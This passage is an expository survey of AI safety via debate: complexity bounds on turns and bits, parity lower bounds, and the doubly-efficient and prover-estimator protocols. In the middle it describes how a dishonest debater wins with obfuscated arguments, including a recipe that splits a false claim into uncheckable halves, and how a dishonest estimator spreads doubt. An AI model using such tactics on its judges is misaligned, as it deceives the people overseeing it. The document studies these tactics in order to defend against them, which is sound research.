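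The link between debate and NC¹ dates back at least to 1981, when Ruzzo proved that the uniform version of NC¹, in which one simple program describes all the circuits, equals alternating logarithmic time. An alternating machine is a computer that leaves some of its choices to two opposed players, so it works like a debate in which the players are the debaters and the machine is the judge. If it runs for only logarithmic time, the players can make only O(log *n*) one-bit choices, and the machine has time to look at only a few bits of the question.

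In the uniform setting, PSPACE is known to be larger than NC¹, because every problem in uniform NC¹ needs only logarithmic memory, and polynomial memory provably solves more problems. These debates fall in the non-uniform setting, where almost everyone expects the same to be true but nobody has proved it.

### A fixed number of turns

A turn limit has a different effect if each turn can be long. Irving and colleagues note that with *t* turns of polynomial length, where *t* is fixed, debate decides the problems at level *t* of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level is NP. At the second level, the answer is yes if Alice has a message that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies:

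∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge. Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ or ∀, and debate covers all of PSPACE only when the number of turns grows with the length of the question.

The holiday example fits the second level if the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice wins only if she names the best. But the debate needs more turns if the judge prefers Bali until someone mentions the passport, and then Alaska until someone mentions the expedited service.

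Longer messages can replace some turns, but the total number of bits the debaters must write rises quickly as the number of rounds falls. In the halving debate over a computation of 2^100 steps, the debaters wrote 10,100 bits in 100 rounds. To finish in ten rounds, Alice would have to cut the disputed stretch into 1,024 parts in each round and write 1,023 states of 100 bits, for a total of about 128 kilobytes over the debate. Five rounds would take 66 megabytes, and two rounds would take 28 petabytes. With any fixed number of rounds, the total grows exponentially with the size of the machine's memory.

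There could be a cleverer method, since nobody has proved that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ from one another or from PSPACE. The best evidence that they differ comes from problems in which some of the facts are held in an oracle. The bounds in Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* imply that, for some oracles, every level is larger than the one below. With such an oracle, debaters can settle some questions in *t* polynomially long turns but not in *t* − 1.

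Irving and colleagues also propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance, and can justify it, when a question is too deep to settle within the turn limit. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to settle. They play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled within the limit. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim.

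Alice must be able to keep the game going against an opponent who wants to end it. Pointing out that some long line of play exists should not be enough, because researchers have constructed artificial games of Go that last more than 10^47 moves, while professional games rarely last more than 400. The judge also must not reward ignorance so readily that debates never produce an answer.

### When the turns are few and short

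If the number of turns is fixed and each one has only O(log *n*) bits, debate is much weaker. A turn of *c* log *n* bits has *n*^*c* possible messages, so it becomes one gate with *n*^*c* inputs. The judge reads O(log *n*) bits of the question, which adds at most two more levels. The result is a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can have any number of inputs, and the problems with such circuits form the class AC⁰. Conversely, the debaters can trace a path down any AC⁰ circuit by choosing one input of a gate on each turn, so these debates decide exactly the problems in non-uniform AC⁰.

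Some useful questions are in this class. Suppose Alice and Bob add a pair of million-digit binary numbers, and Bob claims that a carry enters a certain column. He names a column further right where both numbers have a 1, which would start the carry. If the numbers don't both have a 1 there, Alice names the same column. If they do, she names a column in between where both have a 0, which would stop the carry. The judge reads the two digits in the column Alice names. The debate takes two turns and 40 written bits, and longer numbers need only slightly longer messages. Multiplication is outside AC⁰, so no fixed number of short turns can settle every dispute about a digit of a product.

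### Parity of 4,096 bits

The standard example of a simple problem outside AC⁰ is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Suppose a lamp starts off and a log has 4,096 entries, each 1 if someone pressed the switch at that time and 0 if nobody did. The lamp ends up on if the number of ones is odd. Alice says it ended up off, and Bob says it ended up on.

With three turns, the debate can go like this:

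1. Alice divides the log into 64 blocks of 64 entries and writes the parity of each block, which takes 64 bits. Her parities must add up to an even number.
2. Bob names one block in 6 bits and claims the opposite parity for it. He then writes all 64 entries of that block, which must add up to the parity he claims.
3. Alice names one of those entries, again in 6 bits. The judge reads the real entry in the log. If it differs from what Bob wrote, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

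If the lamp is on, at least one of Alice's parities is false. Bob names a block whose parity is false and copies its real entries, so Alice has no error to point out. If the lamp is off and Alice has told the truth, any claim Bob makes about a block is false, and he must misstate at least one entry to support it. Alice and Bob write 140 bits in total.

With more turns, the debaters can use fewer blocks and split the disputed block again. If they split *t* times into *b* blocks, where *b*^*t* = 4,096, they take *t* + 1 turns and write *t*·*b* + *t* log *b* bits. They can also omit one parity from each list, because the others and the claimed total determine it. The table gives the arithmetic for both versions.

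| Blocks per split | Turns | Bits written, full lists | Bits written, one parity omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 | 4,108 | 4,107 |
| 64 | 3 | 140 | 138 |
| 16 | 4 | 60 | 57 |
| 8 | 5 | 44 | 40 |
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 30 |
| 2 | 13 | 36 | 24 |

The pointers always take 12 bits in total, because together they pick out one entry among 4,096. Adding turns therefore saves bits only in the lists of parities. Going from two turns to three saves nearly 4,000 bits, but going from seven to thirteen saves only six.

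The judge can replace a turn by reading more of the log. After Bob names one of Alice's 64 blocks, the judge could read every entry in that block and compute the parity. The debate would then take two turns and 69 written bits, but the judge would read 64 entries instead of one. None of these reductions would be possible if the debaters could only reveal entries and not make claims about whole blocks.

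The same construction appears in circuit theory. Rossman's *Subspace-Invariant AC⁰ Formulas* (2018) describes parity formulas with *t* + 1 levels and at most *n*·2^(*t*(*b*−1)) leaves, where a leaf is a place where the formula uses a bit of the question. The logarithm of this bound is log *n* + *t*(*b* − 1), the same expression as in the last column of the table.

With two blocks per split, the debaters in effect walk down a circuit of depth 24. A tree of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, computes the same parity in 12 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their depth theorem for gates of any kind, but their proof relies on AND and OR gates, and replacing each XOR gate takes two levels of them. Their method therefore needs 24 written bits for parity rather than 12.

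Even unlimited turns would not bring the total much below 24 bits. A debate with *w* written bits and one entry read expands into a formula with at most 2^*w* leaves. Khrapchenko's 1971 lower bound, which Rossman recalls, is that a parity formula of any depth needs on the order of *n*² leaves, and for 4,096 entries *n*² is 2^24. Under cross-examination, the judge reads only 15 bits of transcript and log combined, but Alice has to write 4,095 bits.

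### How much writing each turn saves

For a debate with a fixed number of turns, Håstad's theorem on parity gives a lower bound. His paper concerns circuits and not debates, so the translation and the bit counts below are a derivation from his theorem, not results he states. He proves that for large enough *n*, a parity circuit of depth *k* must have more than

2^((1/10)^(*k*/(*k*−1)) · *n*^(1/(*k*−1)))

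gates. A debate with *k* turns, *w* written bits and one question bit read expands into a formula of depth at most *k* with fewer than 2^*w* gates. Taking logarithms gives

*w* > (1/10)^(*k*/(*k*−1)) · *n*^(1/(*k*−1)).

With *k* turns, debaters using the block protocol write (*k* − 1)(*n*^(1/(*k*−1)) − 1) + log *n* bits. Both expressions grow with the same root of *n*, which is the square root for three turns, the cube root for four, and so on. Under any three-turn protocol, the number of bits written must grow at least in proportion to √*n*, far faster than log *n*.

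Håstad's proof can be read naturally as an argument about debate. Suppose someone publishes most of the log's entries, chosen at random. With high probability, the last two speakers can now swap places without writing much more. The speaker who moves up then has two turns in a row, which merge into one. The debate is now a turn shorter, but the question is still the parity of the unpublished entries. Repeating this leaves a two-turn debate that is too short to settle the parity of the entries still unpublished.

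A two-level formula can be an OR of many ANDs, and each AND must test every entry. If an AND left out an entry, changing that entry would reverse the right answer but not the AND's result. There are 2^4,095 logs with an odd number of ones, and each needs its own AND with 4,096 leaves, so the formula needs 4,096 × 2^4,095 = 2^4,107 leaves. Rossman proves the general bound of *n*·2^(*n*−1) leaves for all two-level formulas. A two-turn debate over 4,096 entries in which the judge reads one entry therefore needs 4,107 written bits, exactly what the block protocol uses.

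For three turns and 4,096 entries, Håstad's general formula gives a lower bound of only about two bits, even ignoring the condition that *n* must be large. Håstad, Jukna and Pudlák prove a better bound in *Top-Down Lower Bounds for Depth-Three Circuits*, where they show that parity circuits of depth three need at least 2^(0.618√*n*) gates. A three-turn debate must therefore use at least 40 bits. The block protocol uses 138, and the minimum could be anywhere between. The seven-turn protocol uses only 30 bits, which is below the 40-bit minimum for three turns, so allowing more turns provably reduces the number of bits needed.

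The difference is much larger for a log of a trillion entries. With three turns, the debaters must write at least 618,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes. With five turns, the block protocol takes 4,036 bits, or about half a kilobyte.

For four or more turns, the known general bounds are too weak to be useful for 4,096 entries. Rossman proves a much tighter bound, but only for formulas that stay the same when the entries in any even-sized set are swapped with their negations. The block protocol has this symmetry. In any debate that shares it and has *t* + 1 turns, the debaters must write at least *t*(*b* − 1) bits, which is only 12 fewer than the protocol uses. To save more than that, a debate would have to treat ones and zeros less symmetrically.

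Rossman (2015), in *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas*, proves a bound for formulas without assuming the symmetry condition. A formula of depth *t* + 1 that computes the parity of *n* bits needs size 2^Ω(*t*(*n*^(1/*t*) − 1)), where the constant hidden by Ω does not depend on *n* or *t*. This fits debate better than a circuit bound because a formula, unlike a circuit, cannot reuse a gate's output. The bound implies that the amount of writing must be at least a constant multiple of *t*(*n*^(1/*t*) − 1).

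If the debaters write only O(log *n*) bits, this bound also sets a minimum number of turns. Let *u* = (log *n*)/*t*. The bound requires *t*(2^*u* − 1) to be at most a constant times *t*·*u*, which is possible only if *u* stays below some constant. So to settle parity with O(log *n*) bits, the number of turns must grow in proportion to log *n*.

### How far this applies to ordinary questions

Deciding which side won a vote is a much more ordinary problem than deciding whether a log has an odd number of ones, but it is hard in the same way. Håstad proves the same general lower bound for the first problem, majority, as for the second, parity. Håstad and colleagues prove an even higher bound for majority at depth three, 2^(0.849√*n*), so a three-turn debate over 4,096 ballots in which the judge reads one ballot must use at least 55 bits.

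With more turns, the debaters can keep halving the pile of ballots, as they halved the range of numbers when counting primes. After 12 rounds they reach a single ballot, having written 103 bits.

Majority is hard to compute because some votes are close. If 60% of the ballots say yes, a judge who draws 1,000 of them at random with replacement will see the wrong side ahead less than once in a hundred million tries, even without a debate. A worst-case bound applies to any set of rules that must also work when a single ballot decides the vote, so it is a poor guide to how well a short debate does on votes that are usually lopsided.

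Parity has no such easy cases. *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits* (Håstad, 2012) shows that a circuit of depth *d* and size *S* has an advantage over guessing of at most 2^(−Ω(*n*/(log *S*)^(*d*−1))) when computing the parity of random *n*-bit strings. With a fixed number of turns and O(log *n*) written bits, debate's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks almost exponentially as *n* grows, even on randomly chosen logs.

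The difference between these questions depends partly on how many individual facts could reverse the answer. The average sensitivity of a yes/no function is the average number of bits in a random input that would change the output if flipped alone. For parity it is *n*, because flipping any bit always changes the output. Rossman's 2015 theorem limits the average sensitivity of a formula with depth *t* + 1 and size *s* to O((log *s*)/*t*)^*t*. For a debate with *t* + 1 turns in which one bit of the question is read, the limit is (*C*·*w*/*t*)^*t* for some constant *C*. If *w* and *t* are small, debate can settle only questions where, in a typical case, few facts could each reverse the answer.

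A short debate may not work even when a typical case has few decisive facts. Suppose the answer is yes only if the first 100 entries of the log are all ones and the rest have odd parity. For almost every random log, the answer is no and changing one entry doesn't affect it. But whenever the first 100 entries are all ones, the debaters face the full parity problem.

A short debate is guaranteed to suffice when few facts are decisive in every case, not just on average. *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015) proves that if at most *s* single-bit changes can reverse the answer on any input, the problem has a formula of small depth and size *n*^O(*s*). For fixed *s*, the debaters can then walk down that formula using O(log *n*) bits. But Huang proved in 2019 that a judge could answer such questions alone by reading a number of bits polynomial in *s*, so for the smallest values of *s* the judge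 may have little need for a debate.

Many ordinary disputes involve objections and replies rather than counting. Håstad studies an idealised version, a tree of alternating AND and OR gates in which each of the question's *n* bits appears once. With one turn for each of the tree's *k* levels, the debaters can settle the question in about log *n* bits, since they only have to name one leaf. With *k* − 1 turns and a judge who reads one bit of the question, the amount they must write grows like a power of *n* for any fixed *k*. So if a question has this structure, even much longer messages may not make up for losing the last reply.

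Nobody knows how often real questions have such a structure. The bounds also assume the judge can check only individual bits. A judge who can count the presses in a whole log with a spreadsheet doesn't need the parity debate, and one who already knows how long a passport takes can skip part of the holiday debate. In both parity and majority, the honest debater can find the false block by counting, which is much easier than finding the flaw in many other long arguments.

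## When the debaters cannot find the flaw

Cross-examination keeps the judge's reading short because Bob can go through Alice's gates and name the bad one. But Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false without being able to tell which of her steps is wrong, and then he can't give the judge a specific step to check.

### Obfuscated arguments

The problem came up in debates between people. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020), a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 running debates on physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Two people who understood the physics acted as debaters, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges who didn't know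 the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, partly because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from the weak parts of the argument. The team therefore introduced a structure similar to the halving debate. In each round, each debater had up to 250 characters to support their position with two to four claims, and another 250 for objections. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, until the debate reached a depth limit. The judge then decided mainly from the last round.

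The 250-character limit on messages made it hard to precisely define a concept that was new to the judge, so the dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To address this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who did not know what had happened since. With human debaters, a teammate could play the copy. The team called this cross-examination too, although nobody has to write out a whole computation.

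These changes helped, but dishonest debaters could still win with obfuscated arguments. In a typical case described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. A judge who checks a few steps will almost certainly find no error in either case.

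Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, picks a number *X*, and says that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably pick a false one without knowing a factor. Halving the range about 2,000 times would narrow the dispute to a single number that the judge could easily test, but Bob has no practical way to steer the debate to a factor.

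They also give a general recipe. To defend a false statement *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement that nobody can settle. After *d* rounds there are 2^*d* claims, and still only one is false.

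More rounds therefore don't help Bob. Each round makes the disputed claim smaller and easier to check, but Bob must guess which half to pursue. His chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 2 after one round, about 1 in 1,000 after ten and about 1 in a million after twenty. In the halving debate, Bob could always choose the right half because he could compute the true midpoint.

Barnes and Christiano built arguments of this kind about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every claim. The honest arguments were also long. Two already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. At the claims where these arguments stopped, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often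 had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

The evidence comes from worked examples and a modest number of debates, and Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They also say the tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already has many other options. Bob could reply that a flaw in Alice's argument would be hard to find, so his failure to find one proves little. That might work for RSA-2048, since factoring looks much harder than checking a proof about a primality test. In physics, though, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to explain to a layperson.

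Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA is like NP, except that the computer checking the proof may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem, assuming the two differ.

### Writing out every step

If Alice must write out every step in a form that a person could check, Bob needs no special insight, because he can carry out the steps himself and compare the results. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, builds on this idea. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does a polynomial amount of work and the judge does much less. If the computation has *T* steps, each honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* time. When human judgement always gives the same answer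 to the same question, the judge checks one disputed step and consults human judgement at most once.

In practice, people disagree. The paper therefore treats the answer to a question as random, with a fixed probability of yes, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person each time. Alice and Bob then build up the computation bit by bit:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
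2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people. If the share who say yes is too far from Alice's figure, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.
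4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the computation decides it.

The second step fixes the weakness of the 2018 protocol, which let Alice choose convenient random outcomes. If either debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says 75% of people would agree it has a clear methodological flaw. Bob disputes this. The judge then asks raters about that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

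The debaters also need to know what people would say. In the proof, they can consult human judgement as often as their time allows, but in training they would predict it themselves. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only those count towards the checking budget.

A small error in each probability can still add up. If Alice shifts each of a million answers by one in a million, no realistic poll could detect the change in any single answer, but the final result could change substantially. The paper measures this danger with a Lipschitz constant *K*. Suppose we replace human judgement with another source of answers whose probability of saying yes differs by at most δ on every question. The computation is *K*-Lipschitz if this can change the probability that its final answer is yes by at most *K* times δ:

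|Pr(yes with the original answers) − Pr(yes with the new answers)| ≤ *K*·δ.

*K* depends on how the computation combines the answers. If it picks one of *T* questions at random and returns the answer, *K* is 1. If it returns yes only when all *T* answers are yes, *K* can be as large as *T*. If it takes a majority of *T* independent answers, *K* is about 2.5 when 90% of people would say yes to each question, but about 0.8√*T* when people are almost evenly split.

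The main theorem gives the following costs, where ℓ is the length in bits of a question put to human judgement:

- The honest debaters each take time of order *K*²*T* log *T*.
- The judge takes time of order *K*² + ℓ log *T*, which also limits how many bits the judge can read.
- The judge needs on the order of *K*² human answers.

Suppose *T* is a million, *K* is 10 and each question is 1,000 bits long. Leaving out all constants, the judge needs 100 human answers and reads and processes about 20,100 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Each debater does two billion steps of work. Doubling the length of the computation adds only 1,000 bits to the judge's work and requires no more human answers. Doubling *K* to 20 quadruples the human answers needed to 400.

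The missing constants are very large. With the values in the written proof, the judge would need about two billion answers when *K* is 10, and 20 million even when *K* is 1. The proof uses generous margins, so a practical version would need far fewer. But when *K* is 10, an error of one percentage point in every answer could shift the final probability by ten points. Measuring a single probability with a standard error of one point can take 2,500 answers, so a hundred would be too few even by this more lenient standard.

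The protocol also guarantees only that the honest debater wins a single debate at least 60% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the judge would have to take the majority verdict of about 65 debates. If *K* grows as fast as √*T*, as it does for a close majority vote, the number of human answers grows in proportion to *T*, so the protocol saves little or nothing.

The main practical problem is how much Alice has to write. She avoids obfuscation only by writing out the whole human-checkable computation. A model that writes software, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the human-checkable computation can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own computation is short. Under a tight length limit, Alice would have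 to leave most steps unexplained and expand only those Bob disputes. Bob would again have to choose where to look, and Alice could again use an obfuscated argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets Alice leave most of her argument unexpanded, but no longer requires Bob to find the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

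The debate starts with Alice's answer to the question and Bob's probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four parts:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his previous one. If they imply a different probability for the current claim, Alice gains if she correctly named the direction of the error, and loses if she named the wrong one.
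4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

The debate ends after about *d* rounds, when the claim is small enough to check directly. A human then judges whether Bob's last estimate was too high or too low. Each debate therefore needs only one human judgement, and the number of turns grows with the depth of the argument, not with the number of claims in it.

Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one where he is badly wrong, but almost any subclaim she picks will be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only one percentage point. If she does the same in the next round, his error will probably shrink to about a hundredth of a point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing, and Bob now wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

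A dishonest Bob could try the same trick against a true argument. If all 100 subclaims must be true for Alice to be right, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His estimate for each subclaim is then off by only one percentage point, but his account implies that Alice's claim is certainly false. The protocol excludes arguments that are vulnerable to this trick by requiring them to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, under any set of probabilities that gives each true subclaim answer at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

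For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. Scientific evidence is often more stable. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support using a drug. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 do, one wrong study would overturn it, and ρ is 50. Bob could then spread his doubt so thinly over the 50 studies that Alice would have little to attack.

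Stability also limits how well Bob can hide a lie over several rounds. Suppose every claim in a true argument rests on ten true subclaims and holds unless at least five of them are false. Then ρ is 10/5 = 2. If Bob says that Alice's answer has only a 10% chance of being right, his error is 90 points. To stay consistent, he must understate the chance that at least one subclaim is true by 45 points, and Alice can pick that subclaim. His error can halve each round, but after five rounds it is still about 2.8 points. If a claim needed all ten subclaims to be true, his error could fall to less than a thousandth of a point after five rounds.

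The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob's loss when he is finally caught outweighs anything he gained earlier. Alice's incentive to give the right answer is therefore small, on the order of 1/ρ^*d* of the largest reward. The designers estimate that training needs about ρ^*d* debates to produce a useful signal. In the example above, with ten subclaims per claim and five rounds, that is 2^5 = 32 debates and 32 human judgements. If Bob searched for an error by picking subclaims at random, training would need about 10^5 = 100,000 debates.

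The condition excludes many valid arguments, including some in which both debaters know every answer. A mathematical proof usually fails if one step is wrong. The halving debate also gains nothing, because a claim about a stretch of computation is true only if the claims about both halves are true, so *q* and ρ are both 2. A computation of a million steps would still take about a million debates. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. The designers suggest that software could check mathematical steps, with estimates used only for claims based on noisier evidence.

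The paper's original 2025 theorem defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 revision, with three additional authors who found and fixed the error, limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead of in its probability given other answers. The figures here use the corrected definition.

Bob's computing work may be a bigger obstacle than human judgement. The proof lets him use a circuit with a size of order

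*q*·2^(3*q*)·*n*·*d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question and η is the largest extra reward that Alice can gain from Bob's imperfect estimates. Each gate in this circuit may consult Alice's model. With ten subclaims, five rounds, ρ = 2 and a 1,000-bit question, a guarantee that Alice is right on at least 95% of questions requires a circuit of about 10^22 gates, again leaving out constants. The factor 2^(3*q*) alone contributes about a billion, which is why the theorem treats *q* as a small fixed number. A trained model might estimate the probabilities with far less work, but the proof does not establish that.

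The guarantee also assumes that honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim her own breakdown could produce. It further assumes that training reaches an equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a near-optimal response.

### Does logarithmic reading survive?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) leaves open whether a logarithmic reading budget is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power. The protocols above partly answer this question.

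If both honest debaters run in polynomial time and can beat any opponent, anyone could find the right answer in polynomial time by running the two honest strategies against each other and applying the judge's rules. Such debates can therefore settle only problems that a computer could already solve efficiently. Allowing a polynomial amount of advice, as before, these are the problems in P/poly, which have circuits of polynomial size. Cross-examination still settles all of them with the judge reading O(log *n*) bits, and the debaters only have to evaluate the circuit. However, the range of problems shrinks from PSPACE/poly to P/poly, which most theorists believe is much smaller.

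The 2023 protocol covers more problems if Alice can produce a solution or proof that nobody knows how to find in polynomial time. She writes it down first, and the debate is then about whether it is correct. This extends the method to problems in NP, and to those in MA if *K* is small enough. The amount the judge reads still grows with log *T*, but a person may also have to answer about *K*² questions, and Alice still has to write out all *T* steps.

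When Alice cannot write everything out, prover-estimator debate keeps the human work in each debate small but not the total for training. Suppose the full argument has *T* basic claims, so that *q*^*d* = *T*. The required number of debates is then about

ρ^*d* = *T*^(log ρ / log *q*).

With *q* = 10 and ρ = 2, the number of human judgements is roughly *T*^0.3. An argument with 100,000 basic claims needs about 32 judgements, and one with ten billion needs about 1,000. This is far fewer than one per claim, but it still grows as a power of *T*, much faster than log *T*. If every subclaim must be true, ρ equals *q* and the number rises to about one judgement per basic claim.

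Newer work continues to study both the protocols and the condition that limits them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September 2026, uses the 2023 protocol as its model, keeping the polynomial-time debaters and the judge who asks relatively few questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from that October, presents its protocol as instance-optimal. The term usually describes a method that uses close to the fewest resources possible on each individual case, not just the hardest one. Such a protocol could suit the drug example, where the claim is much easier to defend with 66 supporting studies out of 99 than with 50. The work on prover-estimator debate leaves open whether its stability condition is necessary and how much computing Bob must do when ρ is fixed.

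## When the judge can hear only a few pieces of evidence

In the debates described so far, the debaters can make false claims and attack each other's claims. Game theorists have also studied simpler debates, in which the debaters can reveal only true facts and the judge can take in only a few of them. This cap on the number of facts is both a turn limit for the debaters and a reading budget for the judge. A debater can still mislead the judge by choosing which facts to reveal.

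### Two facts out of five

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) work out the best rules for a very small debate of this kind. In one of their examples, which fits the model well, an expert has written five reports comparing two television channels, one for each weekday, and each report names the better channel for that day. Alice wants the judge to prefer channel A and Bob wants channel B. Both have read all the reports, but the judge has read none and wants to pick the channel that won on most days. Each report is equally likely to favour either channel, so there are 32 equally likely cases.

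If Alice could quote three reports, the judge could always reach the right verdict by ruling for her only if she quoted three that favour channel A. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore allow only two quotations in the whole debate, and each debater can quote only reports that favour their own channel. They look for the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest cases.

Suppose first that only Alice speaks. If the judge accepts any two favourable reports, the verdict is wrong in all ten cases where exactly two reports favour channel A. The judge does better by accepting two reports only if both come from Monday to Wednesday, or if they are the Thursday and Friday reports. When at least three reports favour channel A, two of them must fall in the same group, so Alice always wins when she should. She wins wrongly only when exactly two reports favour channel A and both fall in the same group,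 which happens in four cases. No rule for a single speaker leads to fewer mistakes.

Adding Bob makes things slightly worse if both debaters must choose their reports at the same time, because the minimum is then five mistakes. If Bob hears Alice's report before he replies, the minimum falls to three, or about 9% of cases. This rule achieves it:

| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he replies with |
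|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Alice wrongly wins when only Monday and Tuesday favour her, or only Wednesday and Thursday. She wrongly loses when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her.

All five reports carry the same weight, yet neither Monday nor Wednesday counts as an answer to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this. This is because the judge can learn from which day Bob quotes. If Alice quotes Monday, Bob can win by quoting Tuesday if it favours him. If he quotes Wednesday instead, Tuesday must favour channel A. With two days to Bob's one, Alice has a majority unless both Thursday and Friday favour Bob, so she is right with probability 3/4, rather than the 1/2 that the two quotations alone would imply.

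The judge does not have to commit to the rule in advance. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein show that a judge who works out how the debaters choose their facts has no reason to depart from the rule afterwards. For example, if Bob answers Monday with Tuesday, the chance that Alice is right is only one in five.

People may already read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to answer an opponent who had quoted Tuesday's report, and 69% preferred to reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's. In another question, the opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, and 38 students each chose one city where it was improving as their reply. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any of the other three cities. The surveys were small and measured which reply students found persuasive.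 They did not test whether a judge who reasons this way reaches the right verdict.

The best rule would also be difficult to use, because it treats each weekday differently and people usually describe rules in broader terms. Suppose the five facts concern five cities, two of them in the Far East, and the judge's rule can mention only whether a city is in the Far East. The best such rule for a sequential debate requires Bob to answer Alice's city with another from the same group (Far Eastern or not), and it produces seven mistakes. Letting Alice speak alone and asking her for two cities from the same group produces only four. With so few facts, an opponent helps only if the judge can apply a fairly complicated rule.

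### How one refutation can be enough

The judge makes no mistakes if Alice can make a claim that Bob can try to refute. She lists three days that she says favour channel A, and Bob wins only if he can quote a report for one of those days that favours channel B. If three days do favour channel A, she can list those and Bob has no reply. If not, any list of three includes at least one day that favours channel B, and Bob can quote the report for it. The debate needs at most one quotation, fewer than any of the rules above.

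Even without such claims, Glazer and Rubinstein find a rule under which the judge makes no mistakes if debaters can also reveal facts against themselves. For example, suppose Monday, Tuesday and Thursday favour Alice. If she concedes Friday, the rule requires Bob to show that at least one of Monday, Tuesday and Thursday favours him, which he can't do. The judge learns which days to check from the day Alice chooses to concede.

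Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study how much speakers must be able to prove. They call a judge's rule robust if it leads to full and correct conclusions even when the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows that the speakers want opposite things, they need to be able to prove surprisingly little, because one of them has an incentive to correct any mistake.

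Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, illustrates this with two lawyers arguing over damages. Lawyer 1 wants a large award and has no evidence. Lawyer 2 wants a small one, and has time to prove only that the damages do not equal one particular figure. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Lawyer 1 names a figure.
2. Lawyer 2 may disprove that figure, and names one of her own.
3. If lawyer 2 has disproved the first figure, the judge accepts hers. Otherwise the judge accepts the first figure.

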